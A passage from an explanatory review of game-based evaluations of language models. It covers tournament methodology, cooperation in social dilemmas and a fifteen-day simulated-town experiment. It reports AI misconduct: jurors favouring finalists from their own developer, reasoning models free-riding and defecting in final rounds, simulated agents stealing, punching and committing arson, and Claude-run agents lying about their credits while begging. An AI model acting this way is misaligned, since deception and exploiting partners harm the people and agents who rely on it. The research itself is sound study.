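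Other tournaments treat invalid moves more leniently. Shadarevian and colleagues replace an unreadable answer with a random legal move, which happened for at most 0.33% of any model's moves. In Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' chess matches, a model can retry but loses the game after four failures in a row. The best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five and often more than ten. Most retries came late in the game, when the position no longer resembled a memorised opening. The chess rating therefore partly measures whether a model can keep track of the board, though that is arguably part of playing chess.

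### The choice of opponents

During the open stage of MindGames, the organisers kept some weak agents permanently online so that entrants always had an opponent. Some entrants raised their ratings by repeatedly beating these agents. For the final, the organisers fixed the ratings of their own agents and mostly matched entrants against one another.

They have since released a fixed set of opponents for future agents. It contains three of the best small-model agents for Colonel Blotto, the prisoner's dilemma and Codenames, and four for Secret Mafia, chosen partly because they made few errors. A new agent plays 198 games against them, balanced across seats and, in Codenames, across roles. Only the new agent's rating changes, so two teams can compare results from tests run months apart.

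This removes most of the forfeits, but it has limits. Over thirty games of Colonel Blotto, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of 18 percentage points either way. The organisers think stable ratings need more than 15 active agents, but their Secret Mafia set provides only five, including the newcomer. A fixed set of opponents can also saturate, as an exam can, once new agents win nearly every game.

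Another solution is to rate models against opponents of known strength, so that a model's rating doesn't depend on which other language models took part. *LLM CHESS* (2025) has models play opponents with known Elo ratings and finds the rating at which a model's expected score equals its actual score. A model that scores 75% against opponents rated 1000, for example, gets a rating of about 1191. A player that moves at random is rated −122.

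Opponents affect a model's rating more in some games than in others. He et al. calculated separate ratings for their models against stronger, similar and weaker opponents, and a model's rating moved by only 8 Elo points on average, the difference between winning 50% and 51% of games. However, this check covers only opponents' strength, and opponents can also differ in whom they prefer.

### Jurors who favour their own developer's models

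Murphy found that the five jurors who choose the winner of Agent Island tended to favour finalists from their own developer. The analysis covers finals between models from different developers and compares how each finalist fared with jurors from its own developer and with other jurors. It also adjusts for some developers' models being more popular with all jurors.

The overall preference of 8.3 percentage points, mentioned earlier, has a 95% interval of 4.7 to 11.8. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI's finalists, 10.4 for Google's, 7.5 for xAI's and 3.7 for Anthropic's, though only OpenAI's is clearly more than chance on its own. The players have anonymous labels, so the preference may arise because models from one developer respond to the same kinds of argument, rather than from deliberate loyalty.

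The Plackett–Luce rating assumes that the ratio between two players' chances of winning is the same whoever else is at the table. OpenAI jurors' preference for OpenAI finalists violates this assumption. If two finalists are equally persuasive and only one is from OpenAI, a neutral juror is equally likely to choose either, but an OpenAI juror chooses the OpenAI finalist with a probability of 65.7%.

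| OpenAI jurors out of five | OpenAI finalist's chance of winning | Ratio of the two finalists' chances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 56% | 1.27 |
| 2 | 62% | 1.62 |

No single pair of skill numbers can produce all three ratios. The published rating is in effect an average over the juries in the games that were played. If OpenAI entered more models, its existing models' ratings would tend to rise even if they played no better.

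OpenAI's models filled 1,500 of the 6,993 places in the 999 games, or 21%, so a typical jury would include about one of them. One OpenAI juror raises an OpenAI finalist's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, or about an eighth more wins. GPT-5.2's skill rating is 2.7 times that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, so by this rough estimate the jurors' preference can explain only a small part of that gap. It matters more between models with similar ratings. Murphy didn't test whether models also spare models from their own company in the earlier elimination votes, which would add to the effect.

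### Scores, seats and the number of games

Game Arena, a project of Google DeepMind and the data-science competition site Kaggle, shows how designers can deal with luck by running many games. For this project, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran 40 chess games and 20,000 poker hands for every pair of models, and 31,472 games of Werewolf.

In poker, each pair of models plays a sequence of 100 hands, then swaps seats and replays it with each other's cards. Some luck remains, because different play leads to different situations. Ten models played 900,000 hands in all, or 180,000 each, compared with about 3,800 each in an earlier poker tournament.

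The rankings also depend on how games are scored. Poker results are given in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) won per 100 hands. GPT-5 mini came last by far, losing 95, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. Its wins tended to be small and its losses large. Grok 4 came third with a gain of 27, but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, and one of those was GPT-5 mini, which it beat 90% of the time. Scoring by matches won would make GPT-5 mini look better and probably make Grok 4 look worse. The models were told to maximise their expected winnings, so the amount won is the fairer score here. Shadarevian and colleagues also told models to maximise chips, and as noted earlier, their ranking by wins correlated with their ranking by chips at only 0.77.

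A game's rules can favour one side. In trial games of Werewolf with Gemini 3 Pro in every seat, the villagers won 73% of the time under standard rules. The Seer, who learns one player's role each night, could announce what it had learned at once, and the Doctor could then protect the Seer every night. The designers stopped the Doctor from protecting the same player twice in a row or protecting itself, made tied votes harmless, and rotated the order of speaking and voting. With these changes, the villagers won 57% of the time.

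In chess, the concern was that the models kept choosing the same opening, the Sicilian Defence. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore ran a second tournament that started from 20 popular openings. The two rankings correlate at 0.99, and only the top two models changed places.

Smaller tournaments leave more to chance. In *Who is a Better Player* (2025), each pair of 20 models played each of five games once, and the tournament was run three times. A model with a 60% chance of beating another in a single game will win most of three games only 65% of the time, compared with 87% for most of 40 games. The final ratings are more reliable than the result between any one pair, because each model played 57 games of each type, but three meetings per pair are still far fewer than the 150 or so that Mammadli and colleagues needed.

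Long games make it easy to overestimate how much evidence there is. In *CodeClash* (2025), models compete at software engineering over several rounds, and the scores within a tournament aren't independent because a model that gains an early advantage may keep it. Ten rounds can therefore contain much less information than ten separate matches, so *CodeClash* counts the whole tournament as one win or loss. For the same reason, Game Arena estimates its poker margins from whole 100-hand sequences instead of single hands.

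Rankings can be odd when a model has played very few games. GPT-5.4 Pro is 20th of 49 in Agent Island after playing one game and losing it. Murphy's method starts every model at a skill of 1, and one loss barely changes that. The interval for the model's skill, from 0.02 to 3.35, is a better guide than its rank.

### Do games agree with one another?

If games measured one strategic ability well, their rankings should agree. Eight models played all three of the games in Game Arena.

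| Model | Chess | Werewolf | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

The rank correlation is 0.62 between chess and Werewolf, 0.21 between Werewolf and poker, and 0.02 between chess and poker. With eight models, none of these correlations can be distinguished from zero. But Gemini 3 Pro's fall in poker is far too large to be luck, given the number of hands, and its caution may explain it. When its opponent opened with a raise, it folded 44% of the time and re-raised only 6% of the time, making it the most cautious of the ten poker players by both measures. Such caution hurts a player in two-player poker but does no obvious harm in chess.

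Model rankings agree better across games of a similar kind. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, tested nine models on ten board games, including Splendor, Carcassonne and Ark Nova. Players in these games build up resources and compete for limited opportunities, but can't talk or negotiate. A typical match takes from 54 decisions in 7 Wonders to 473 in Ark Nova, counting all three players.

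Some models played with more than one harness, so there were 12 entrants. When the researchers ranked the entrants on nine games and compared that ranking with the one from the tenth game, 84% of pairs were in the same order on average. Kendall's tau, which is based on the share of pairs in the same order, was 0.66, which typically corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.85. Two individual games would probably agree less, because an average over nine games is steadier than the result of a single game.

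The averages also hide large differences between games. GPT-5.6 Terra finished ahead of 50% of its opponents overall, but 79% in the economic game Brass: Birmingham and 33% in the tile-laying game Azul. The harness can matter as much as the model. Qwen3.8-Max finished ahead of 70% of its opponents with the Qwen Code harness and 58% with OpenCode. It did 42 points better with Qwen Code than with OpenCode in The Castles of Burgundy, but 33 points worse in Ark Nova.

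Each entrant played each game only 12 times, so a gap of up to about 33 points between two entrants in one game could be luck. Zhang and colleagues report 30 such comparisons between harnesses. Four show a gap of at least that size, and all four involve Qwen3.8-Max. Chance alone would produce one or two.

He and colleagues also found real differences between types of game. If noise were the only source of disagreement, their rankings for normal-form, bluffing and economic games would have had correlations of about 0.94, 0.95 and 0.82 with the overall ranking. The actual correlations were much lower.

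Comparing separate studies is harder, because they test different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro is joint third of 12 in Shadarevian and colleagues' betting games and 14th of 49 in Agent Island. This looks like a large drop, but it is in the top 30% of both fields. Only two of the 13 models ahead of it in Agent Island also played the betting games. Four models clearly appear in both studies:

| Model | Betting games (chips per game) | Agent Island (skill) |
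|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | 2.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | 1.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | 1.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | 0.73 |

Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swap ranks between the betting games and Agent Island, and their gap in Agent Island is small enough to be luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 are level in the betting games, but GPT-5.4 would win 69% of their head-to-head matches in Agent Island. That gap is about 3.5 standard errors, which is too large to be luck and probably too large for the jurors' preference to explain. The betting games involve two players and no conversation, while Agent Island is mostly persuasion, so the two models may well differ in skills that one kind of game tests and the other doesn't.

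Model rankings can differ even between two games that both involve talking and voting. Six models appear in both Agent Island and Game Arena's Werewolf, and their rankings correlate at only 0.31. Almost all of the disagreement comes from Gemini 3 Flash, which ranks first of the six in Werewolf and fifth in Agent Island. Without it, the correlation is 0.9. With so few models, including or excluding a single unusual one can therefore change whether a study finds strong or weak agreement.

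### What more play can fix

Playing more games reduces the noise in game rankings. A win rate from 30 games has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, and one from 400 games has a margin of about 5. Adding questions to an exam also makes its scores more precise, but it can't fix an exam that measures the wrong skill, as when a physics exam is used to predict how well a model bargains.

Werewolf can rank models consistently when there are enough games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues looked for rock-paper-scissors cycles among the models and found an average of about two in random samples of 1,000 games and 0.05 in samples of 31,472. The full set of results contained none, so the apparent cycles were noise. Shadarevian and colleagues found similar consistency in their betting games, where 41 of the 47 pairs that met finished in the order the ranking predicts, and none of the six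 exceptions was clearly more than chance. Rankings could also require fewer games. Game Arena gives every pair the same number, including pairs where one model nearly always wins, but its designers plan to shift games to closely matched pairs.

Playing more games reduces only random error, and a game, like an exam, can measure the wrong thing. Ten times as many games of Secret Mafia under the same rules would have measured the same mixture of deception and error survival more precisely. Jurors' preferences would still affect the Agent Island ratings after more rounds. However many poker hands are played, they cannot establish how closely the poker and chess rankings agree if too few models play both games.

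Fixing these faults means changing the rules, the jury or the field of players, preferably before the main tournament. The Game Arena team ran 2,000 trial games to compare four versions of Werewolf before choosing one. The MindGames organisers measured how badly errors had affected Secret Mafia only after the final, when the ranking was complete.

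## Cooperation and defection in repeated dilemma games

A game ranking measures only skill, even if it is perfectly reliable. To study conduct, researchers often use social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone is worse off if all of them are selfish. All the players in a dilemma can do well at once, unlike in SocialGym's economic games, where the winner is whoever has the most. Researchers can also classify each choice directly as cooperation or defection.

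### Why selfish play hurts the group

In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a shared pot. The pot grows by a fixed factor, and the players divide it equally, whatever each of them put in. If each of *N* players starts with *e* points, a player who contributes *c* ends the round with

(*e* − *c*) + *α* × (everyone's contributions) / *N*

where *α* is the factor by which the pot grows. The game is a dilemma when *α* is more than 1 but less than *N*. A contributed point is then worth more than one point to the group, but less than one to the player who gave it.

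Li and Shirado (2025) used a simple public goods game in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. Each of four players has 100 points and contributes all or none of them to a pot, which is then doubled.

| Other players who contribute | Points for contributing | Points for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 250 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |

Keeping the points pays 50 more in every row. But if all four players keep them, each finishes with 100 instead of 200.

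In a shared-resource game, or commons game, players take from a common stock instead of adding to one. The best-known version for language models is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Theory of Scene* (2026) summarises its rules. A lake holds up to 100 units of fish. In each of up to 12 rounds, every player takes some fish, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than 5 units remain, the lake collapses.

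Suppose five players each take 10 units from a lake that holds 100. The remaining 50 double to 100 before the next round. If one player takes 30 instead, only 30 units remain, and the lake refills to 60. To get it back to 100, the players can take only 2 units each in the next round. Compared with everyone taking 10 in both rounds, the greedy player gains 12 units and the other four lose 8 each, so the group is 20 units worse off.

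The two games test a model's ability in different ways. In a single public goods round, a player that works out the payoffs will see that it earns the most by keeping everything. In the commons game, a player may wipe out the fish by accident because it can't work out how they regrow.

### Reasoning and free-riding

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally do better on hard exams than models that answer at once. Li and Shirado compared both kinds of model from four developers in single-round games, running 100 trials of each game with each model. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player either keeps 100 points or gives them to a partner, who receives double. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

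| Without and with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% and 16% | 96% and 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96% and 3% | 100% and 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% and 0% | 23% and 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, normal and extended thinking | 100% and 96% | 99% and 93% |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair, but the differences between developers are just as large. Claude cooperated almost every time even with extended thinking, while DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model in its pair, rarely cooperated. The Claude pair best isolates the effect of reasoning because it compares one model in two modes. Its drop in cooperation is the smallest or nearly the smallest. The two OpenAI models also differ in their training, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the drop between them.

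Li and Shirado tested reasoning more directly by making GPT-4o work through a list of steps before choosing. Its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to ensure self-interest. The instructions hadn't told it to maximise its own points, so it also settled on an aim while reasoning.

They then put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds. Within a mixed group, o1 earned more by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less. But all-GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 points on average, against 740 for all-o1 groups. These figures appear to be a group's total gain over keeping all its points, which can't exceed 4,000. That would mean the groups cooperated in about 98% and 19% of choices, respectively. So o1 would rank above GPT-4o in a tournament of mixed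 groups, but far below it in a comparison of single-model groups.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a longer game of 15 rounds with seven players. In each round, players first choose between a group that allows rewards and punishments and one that doesn't. Each player then has 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a pot, which is multiplied by 1.6. Players also get another 20 tokens, which members of the first group can spend on rewards and punishments. A reward costs one token and gives the recipient one, while a punishment costs one and takes three from its target. If nobody contributes or punishes, everyone earns 40 tokens a round, and if everyone contributes all of their first 20, they earn 52.

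| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Choices of 5 tokens or fewer | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
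| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The four models without explicit reasoning gave the most. When o1-mini explained a decision to give nothing, it wrote that this "allows me to maximize my own payoff", which is correct for a single round. The pattern largely held when the researchers changed the game's numbers or presented the game as a story, though they tested these variations only with Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini.

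o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that reasoning causes selfishness. The high setting had only one run, but contributions also rose from the low setting to the medium one, which had five runs each. Earnings are also a poor guide to how cooperative the players were. At the high setting, o3-mini contributed the most but earned less than a group that never contributed. Contributions of that size should bring each player about 47.5 tokens a round, but punishments destroyed roughly ten of them.

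Other comparisons find little or no effect of reasoning. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games, most of them lasting ten rounds, and included three pairs of models with and without thinking. Across the study's ten cooperation games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 40% of the time without thinking and 39% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 29% and 27% of the time. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than V3 (37% against 31%). Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, scored two similar pairs in a public goods game and found gaps of only one or two points out of 100. These scores can also count payoffs, so they aren't pure cooperation rates.

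The games' rules may explain some of this disagreement. Careful reasoning favours defection in a single round, but it can favour cooperation over ten known rounds with the same partner, because the partner can retaliate. Li and Shirado didn't tell their models that the ten-round game would continue. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the players' labels every round, so a player couldn't build a reputation or retaliate against a particular opponent. In both studies, careful reasoning gave little basis for expecting cooperation to be returned.

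### When restraint takes skill

GovSim gives the clearest sign that more capable models can also cooperate more. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that in the original study, smaller models consistently used up the shared resource despite good intentions. Those models seem to have lacked foresight more than generosity. GovSim can also give players a line explaining what would happen if everyone took as much as they were about to take. A model that preserves the resource only with this hint was willing to hold back but hadn't worked out how much was safe to take.

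More recent models still struggle. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran a modified GovSim with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. The five players each need 7 units a round to stay in the game, or 35 in total, and a full lake can supply 50 a round indefinitely. Yet only 52.5% of 40 groups completed all 12 rounds without losing anyone to hunger, and in 27.5% the lake collapsed or nobody was left.

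In a harder version, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 28 units a round. Rehm let the players pass laws, including laws to expel a member. Extended reasoning raised the share of groups that finished without anyone starving from 2.5% to 27.5%. But all eleven groups that succeeded with reasoning had expelled at least one member, and Rehm counts only starvation, not expulsion, as a loss. The result could count as good management of a scarce resource or as harsh treatment of the expelled players.

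Vallinder and Hughes's donor-game study, also from 2024, added evolution. In a donor game, a player can give up some resources so that another receives more, without any direct return. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues summarise the study as finding that repeated play combined with selection across generations could produce social norms. If so, a model's initial generosity may not predict how a population of its copies will play after selection has favoured some strategies.

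### A 48-fold range in cooperation

Affonso's study covers the widest range of models. Its ten cooperation games include four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and a commons game. Cooperation averaged 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Scores for coordinating with a partner varied far less, from 0.62 to 0.85 across all 25 models.

But the models at the two ends of this range faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, played one another, copies of themselves and a set of simple programs, five times per match-up. Nine leading models, including Opus 4.6, played only the programs, once each. The programs include one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move.

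In rounds after the opponent had cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2%, so the difference between them doesn't come from the choice of opponents.

Smaller gaps between models are less reliable. Affonso notes that Anthropic's four larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its small Haiku model about 40%, which might mean that cooperation grows with capability. However, Haiku's opponents had cooperated in half of the previous rounds, while Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72%. If both models had faced opponents who cooperated half the time and had responded as before, Haiku would have cooperated about 37% of the time after the first round and Opus 4.6 about 49%, which narrows the gap from 32 points to 12. This correction may go too far, since programs such as tit-for-tat cooperate more when the model does.

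Changes from one generation to the next are easier to interpret, because the following models all belong to the group of sixteen.

| Generation | OpenAI | Google | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4o Mini, 50% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 8% | 29% |
| Second | GPT-4.1 Mini, 39% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 29% | 34% |
| Third | GPT-5 Mini, 6% | Gemini 3 Flash, 57% | 32% |

Both companies' models became more capable over this period, but OpenAI's became much less cooperative and Google's much more so. The average hardly moved, so a study that pooled the two companies' models would find almost no relationship between capability and cooperation.

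### The last round

An average cooperation rate also may not show in which rounds a model defects. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, two cooperating players get 3 points each and two defecting players get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates earns 30 points over ten rounds, and one who always defects earns 14. Cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 32, because the opponent has no chance to respond.

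Gemini 3 Pro's choices came close to this pattern. Across the cooperation games, it cooperated 54% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10–20% for people typically. Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that the model may not have applied the reasoning that favours defection at the end. Varying the announced length of the game could help distinguish these explanations.

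Anyone ranking these models has to decide what to reward. Against tit-for-tat, the model that defects at the end scores two more points than the one that keeps cooperating, but a partner who expected cooperation to last would have been better off with the cooperative model.

### Equal exam scores, different conduct

Affonso writes that these dispositions "cannot be inferred from capability benchmarks", but doesn't calculate their correlation with any benchmark. Six of the models have scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index that appeared earlier, and all six played only against the fixed programs.

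| Model | Index score | Cooperation (95% interval) | Cooperation after the opponent cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 | 48% (40–57%) | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | 72% (64–79%) | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 36% (26–46%) | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 153.4 | 71% (64–78%) | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.6 | 70% (62–79%) | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | 69% (62–76%) | 89% |

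The first three models are within about one point of each other on the index, but Opus 4.6 cooperated twice as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger difference than chance would explain. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 are nearly nine index points apart, yet they cooperated at almost the same rate.

Across all six models, the rank correlation is −0.09, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.78, which is too wide to rule out a strong relationship in either direction. The six models also aren't independent cases, since four come from one developer. The number of cooperation trials ranges from 56 to 90, so the models may not have played the same mix of games. The table does show that models with equal index scores can behave differently, because a few clear examples are enough to establish that.

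Affonso finds that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability does. But cooperation varies widely among each developer's models, from 39% to 72% for Anthropic, 2% to 54% for OpenAI and 8% to 57% for Google.

### Size and family

Mammadli and colleagues tested three Granite models in Chicken, and only the middle-sized one ever chose to dare, so models from the same family can play very differently. Each game lasted a single round, so the results show how a model behaves towards an opponent it will not face again.

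The study's overall correlation of 0.37 between model size and payoff also varied by game. It was 0.12 in Stag Hunt, where two players do best by cooperating but each has a safer option, and 0.66 in Cournot Duopoly, where two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as the total rises. Cournot Duopoly is a dilemma because the firms earn the most together if both limit production, but each can gain by producing more. The Llama and Qwen models competed hard in it, while most of the Granite and Mistral models restrained their output. Llama 3.3 70B earned the most. The larger models' higher payoffs may therefore come partly from taking advantage of others' restraint, so this correlation isn't evidence that larger models cooperate more.

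Mammadli and colleagues also measured seven tendencies, such as how often a model took risks or matched its opponent's restraint. Two combinations of these, which the researchers interpret as competitiveness and trust, accounted for 69% of the differences between models. This suggests that a model's choices in different games are at least partly related, although ten models are too few to establish that the pattern holds generally.

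*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested a single model family, Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, to isolate the effect of size. The models played a ten-round public goods game in groups of four. Size had no significant effect on their first contribution, but larger models gave slightly less in the later rounds. Extra training to follow instructions clearly affected both first and later contributions. At every size, the models' contributions stayed level or rose over the ten rounds, whereas people's usually fall.

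### One model, several reputations

Llama 3.3 70B is among the most cooperative models in two studies and among the least cooperative in a third, which suggests that cooperation is not a stable disposition. It was the most generous model in the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, giving 94% of its tokens. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), it cooperated in every round of a prisoner's dilemma. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 20% of the time, and less often after its opponent cooperated (14%) than after its opponent defected (22%).

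GPT-4o's results conflict as well. It cooperated in 95% of Li and Shirado's single-round prisoner's dilemmas, but *CoopEval* (2026) reports that all its models, including GPT-4o, nearly always defected when no mechanism such as repetition encouraged them to cooperate. Li and Shirado described the choice as giving points to a partner or keeping them, which may have made generosity seem the natural answer. Wording had a large effect in Rehm's study, where models voted on a law that would remove them from the group. Adding one sentence to the prompt could raise their support from 2.5% to 91%.

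The number of past rounds a model is shown can also affect how often it cooperates. In *The Memory Curse*, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when shown one previous round and 25% when shown 80. Three other models, including Llama 3.3 70B, cooperated almost every time regardless of how many rounds they were shown. A harness that gives models a longer history could therefore change how they rank on cooperation.

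Models may also recognise the game. Affonso replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters, but kept the standard textbook payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0. A model trained on that literature could know two defensible strategies. One is to defect, as theory recommends for a game with a known end, and the other is tit-for-tat, which won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments. GPT-5 Nano's choices resemble the first and Opus 4.6's the second. Teo's results also suggest that models recall a response to a type of game instead of working one out from the details. The apparent difference in character may therefore be partly a difference in which textbook answer each model gives, and it might not carry over to a dilemma that the models don't recognise.

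### Is conduct independent of exam rank?

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) comes close to testing this directly, although it uses LMArena ratings instead of exam scores. Ten copies of one model work on tasks for 20 rounds and can help one another without giving anything up. The rank correlation between LMArena rating and results was 0.08 across eight models, but with so few models the confidence interval runs from about −0.66 to 0.74. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Because the agents lost nothing by helping, the calculated selfishness that Li and Shirado describe can't explain o3's poor result.

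A correlation near zero can hide two strong, opposite trends, as the OpenAI and Google models show, so it wouldn't prove that behaviour is independent of benchmark rank. In a single public goods round, the ability to calculate payoffs makes defection more attractive, while in a commons game the same ability can preserve the lake. An average over both kinds of game could also show no effect of capability, even if it mattered in each.

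More capable models are not consistently more selfish or more cooperative. Google's models became more cooperative as they improved, but OpenAI's small models did not fit this pattern. Among the leading models, a buyer can't assume that two with the same exam score will treat a partner the same way.

A better test would give many models the same opponents and several wordings of each game, then compare cooperation with exam scores separately for each developer's models. It would need more models than any of these studies used. Even with 25 independent models, a researcher could barely distinguish a correlation of 0.4 from zero, and models from the same developer provide less information than independent ones.

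## Simulated towns, businesses and contests that run for days

Researchers can repeat a ten-round dilemma hundreds of times, but not a simulation that lasts two weeks. The few long simulations that exist have had only a handful of runs per model, and the cause of their results is often unclear. They are best read like case reports in medicine, which can establish that something happens but rarely how often or why.

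### Five towns for fifteen days

The best-known case is a simulated town built by Emergence AI, a New York company. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of the town, each with ten agents, that ran for 15 days. Four copies each used a different model for all ten agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture of all four models. The agents' roles, the rules and the starting conditions were the same in all five.

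Each agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if it reaches zero. To stay alive, an agent normally has to

1. produce something that others can check, such as a blog post,
2. present it at the Victory Arch, where the agents vote on who deserves a grant of credits, and
3. go home and spend credits on energy.

Each agent starts with three credits. Agents can also ask others for credits or steal up to ten at a time. An agent can also die if the town hall removes it, which requires 70% of the agents to agree.

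The agents have more than 120 tools, many of which work only in certain places. They can write laws, do research at the library, send messages, hug one another and propose new tools. They can also steal, punch one another and set fire to buildings, all of which the researchers count as crimes.

The crime figures below come from Emergence AI's announcement, *Emergence World*, and the rest come from the paper. A deception counts only if the town's records confirm it, for example when an agent says it has no credits but the ledger shows it has some.

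| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed deceptions | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (after about 4 days) | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (within 7 days) | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 12 | 15 |

Most readers saw these results presented as a ranking of the models. Angelo (2026) reported them in the Fortune article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, whose headline called Claude the safest and said that Grok had gone extinct.

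### Unequal models

The four models did not have similar static scores, which makes the contrast between the towns less informative. Akkil and colleagues matched the models roughly by price and report no exam results. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Sonnet 4.6 scores 153.4, Gemini 3 Flash 150.7 and GPT-5 mini about 147. That range is wider than the five-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2. Grok 4.1 Fast ran in its non-reasoning version, so scores for the reasoning version are a poor guide to how able its agents were.

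Among the three models with usable scores, survival is consistent with rank on the index. All the agents run by the two higher-scoring models survived, and all those run by the lowest-scoring model died. Crime doesn't follow the index, since the middle model's agents committed nearly all of it. Three models are far too few to establish either pattern, but these results are what one would expect if exams predict skill better than conduct.

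GPT-5-mini's failure is still surprising because the model was one of the two strongest players in He and colleagues' SocialGym. A SocialGym game lasts dozens of turns at most, and the harness prompts each player for its next move. In the town, an agent has to notice that its energy is falling and plan a way to earn credits. The GPT-5-mini agents mostly failed to do this, and they never voted.

### Survival and good behaviour

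Gemini's town and Grok's town both had about 46 crimes a day (683 in 15 days and 183 in about four days, respectively). Per action, the Gemini agents broke the rules slightly more often than the Grok agents did (5.3% against 4.6%). Some accounts nevertheless treated the surviving towns as the orderly ones. OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states in its summary that Claude and Gemini "maintained order".

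The two towns therefore differed much more in whether the agents survived than in how they behaved. It isn't clear that violence killed the Grok agents. One of them, Mira, failed at the basic task of recharging. It told others that it was dying and needed one credit while it held about 15, and it starved without ever recharging. Theft and arson may have made survival harder for others, but the published results don't separate the effects of these crimes from failures like Mira's.

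A low crime count can be misleading in the same way. GPT-5-mini's agents committed only two crimes, but they also neglected almost everything else, so the low count isn't good evidence of restraint. A town whose agents die early also has less time to accumulate crimes.

### Lies in the peaceful town

Claude's town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions. In all 18 cases, an agent that still had credits claimed to have none, usually while begging for one. Akkil and colleagues separately counted another 11 flagged messages from experiments in which agents agreed to spread false claims and measure the response.

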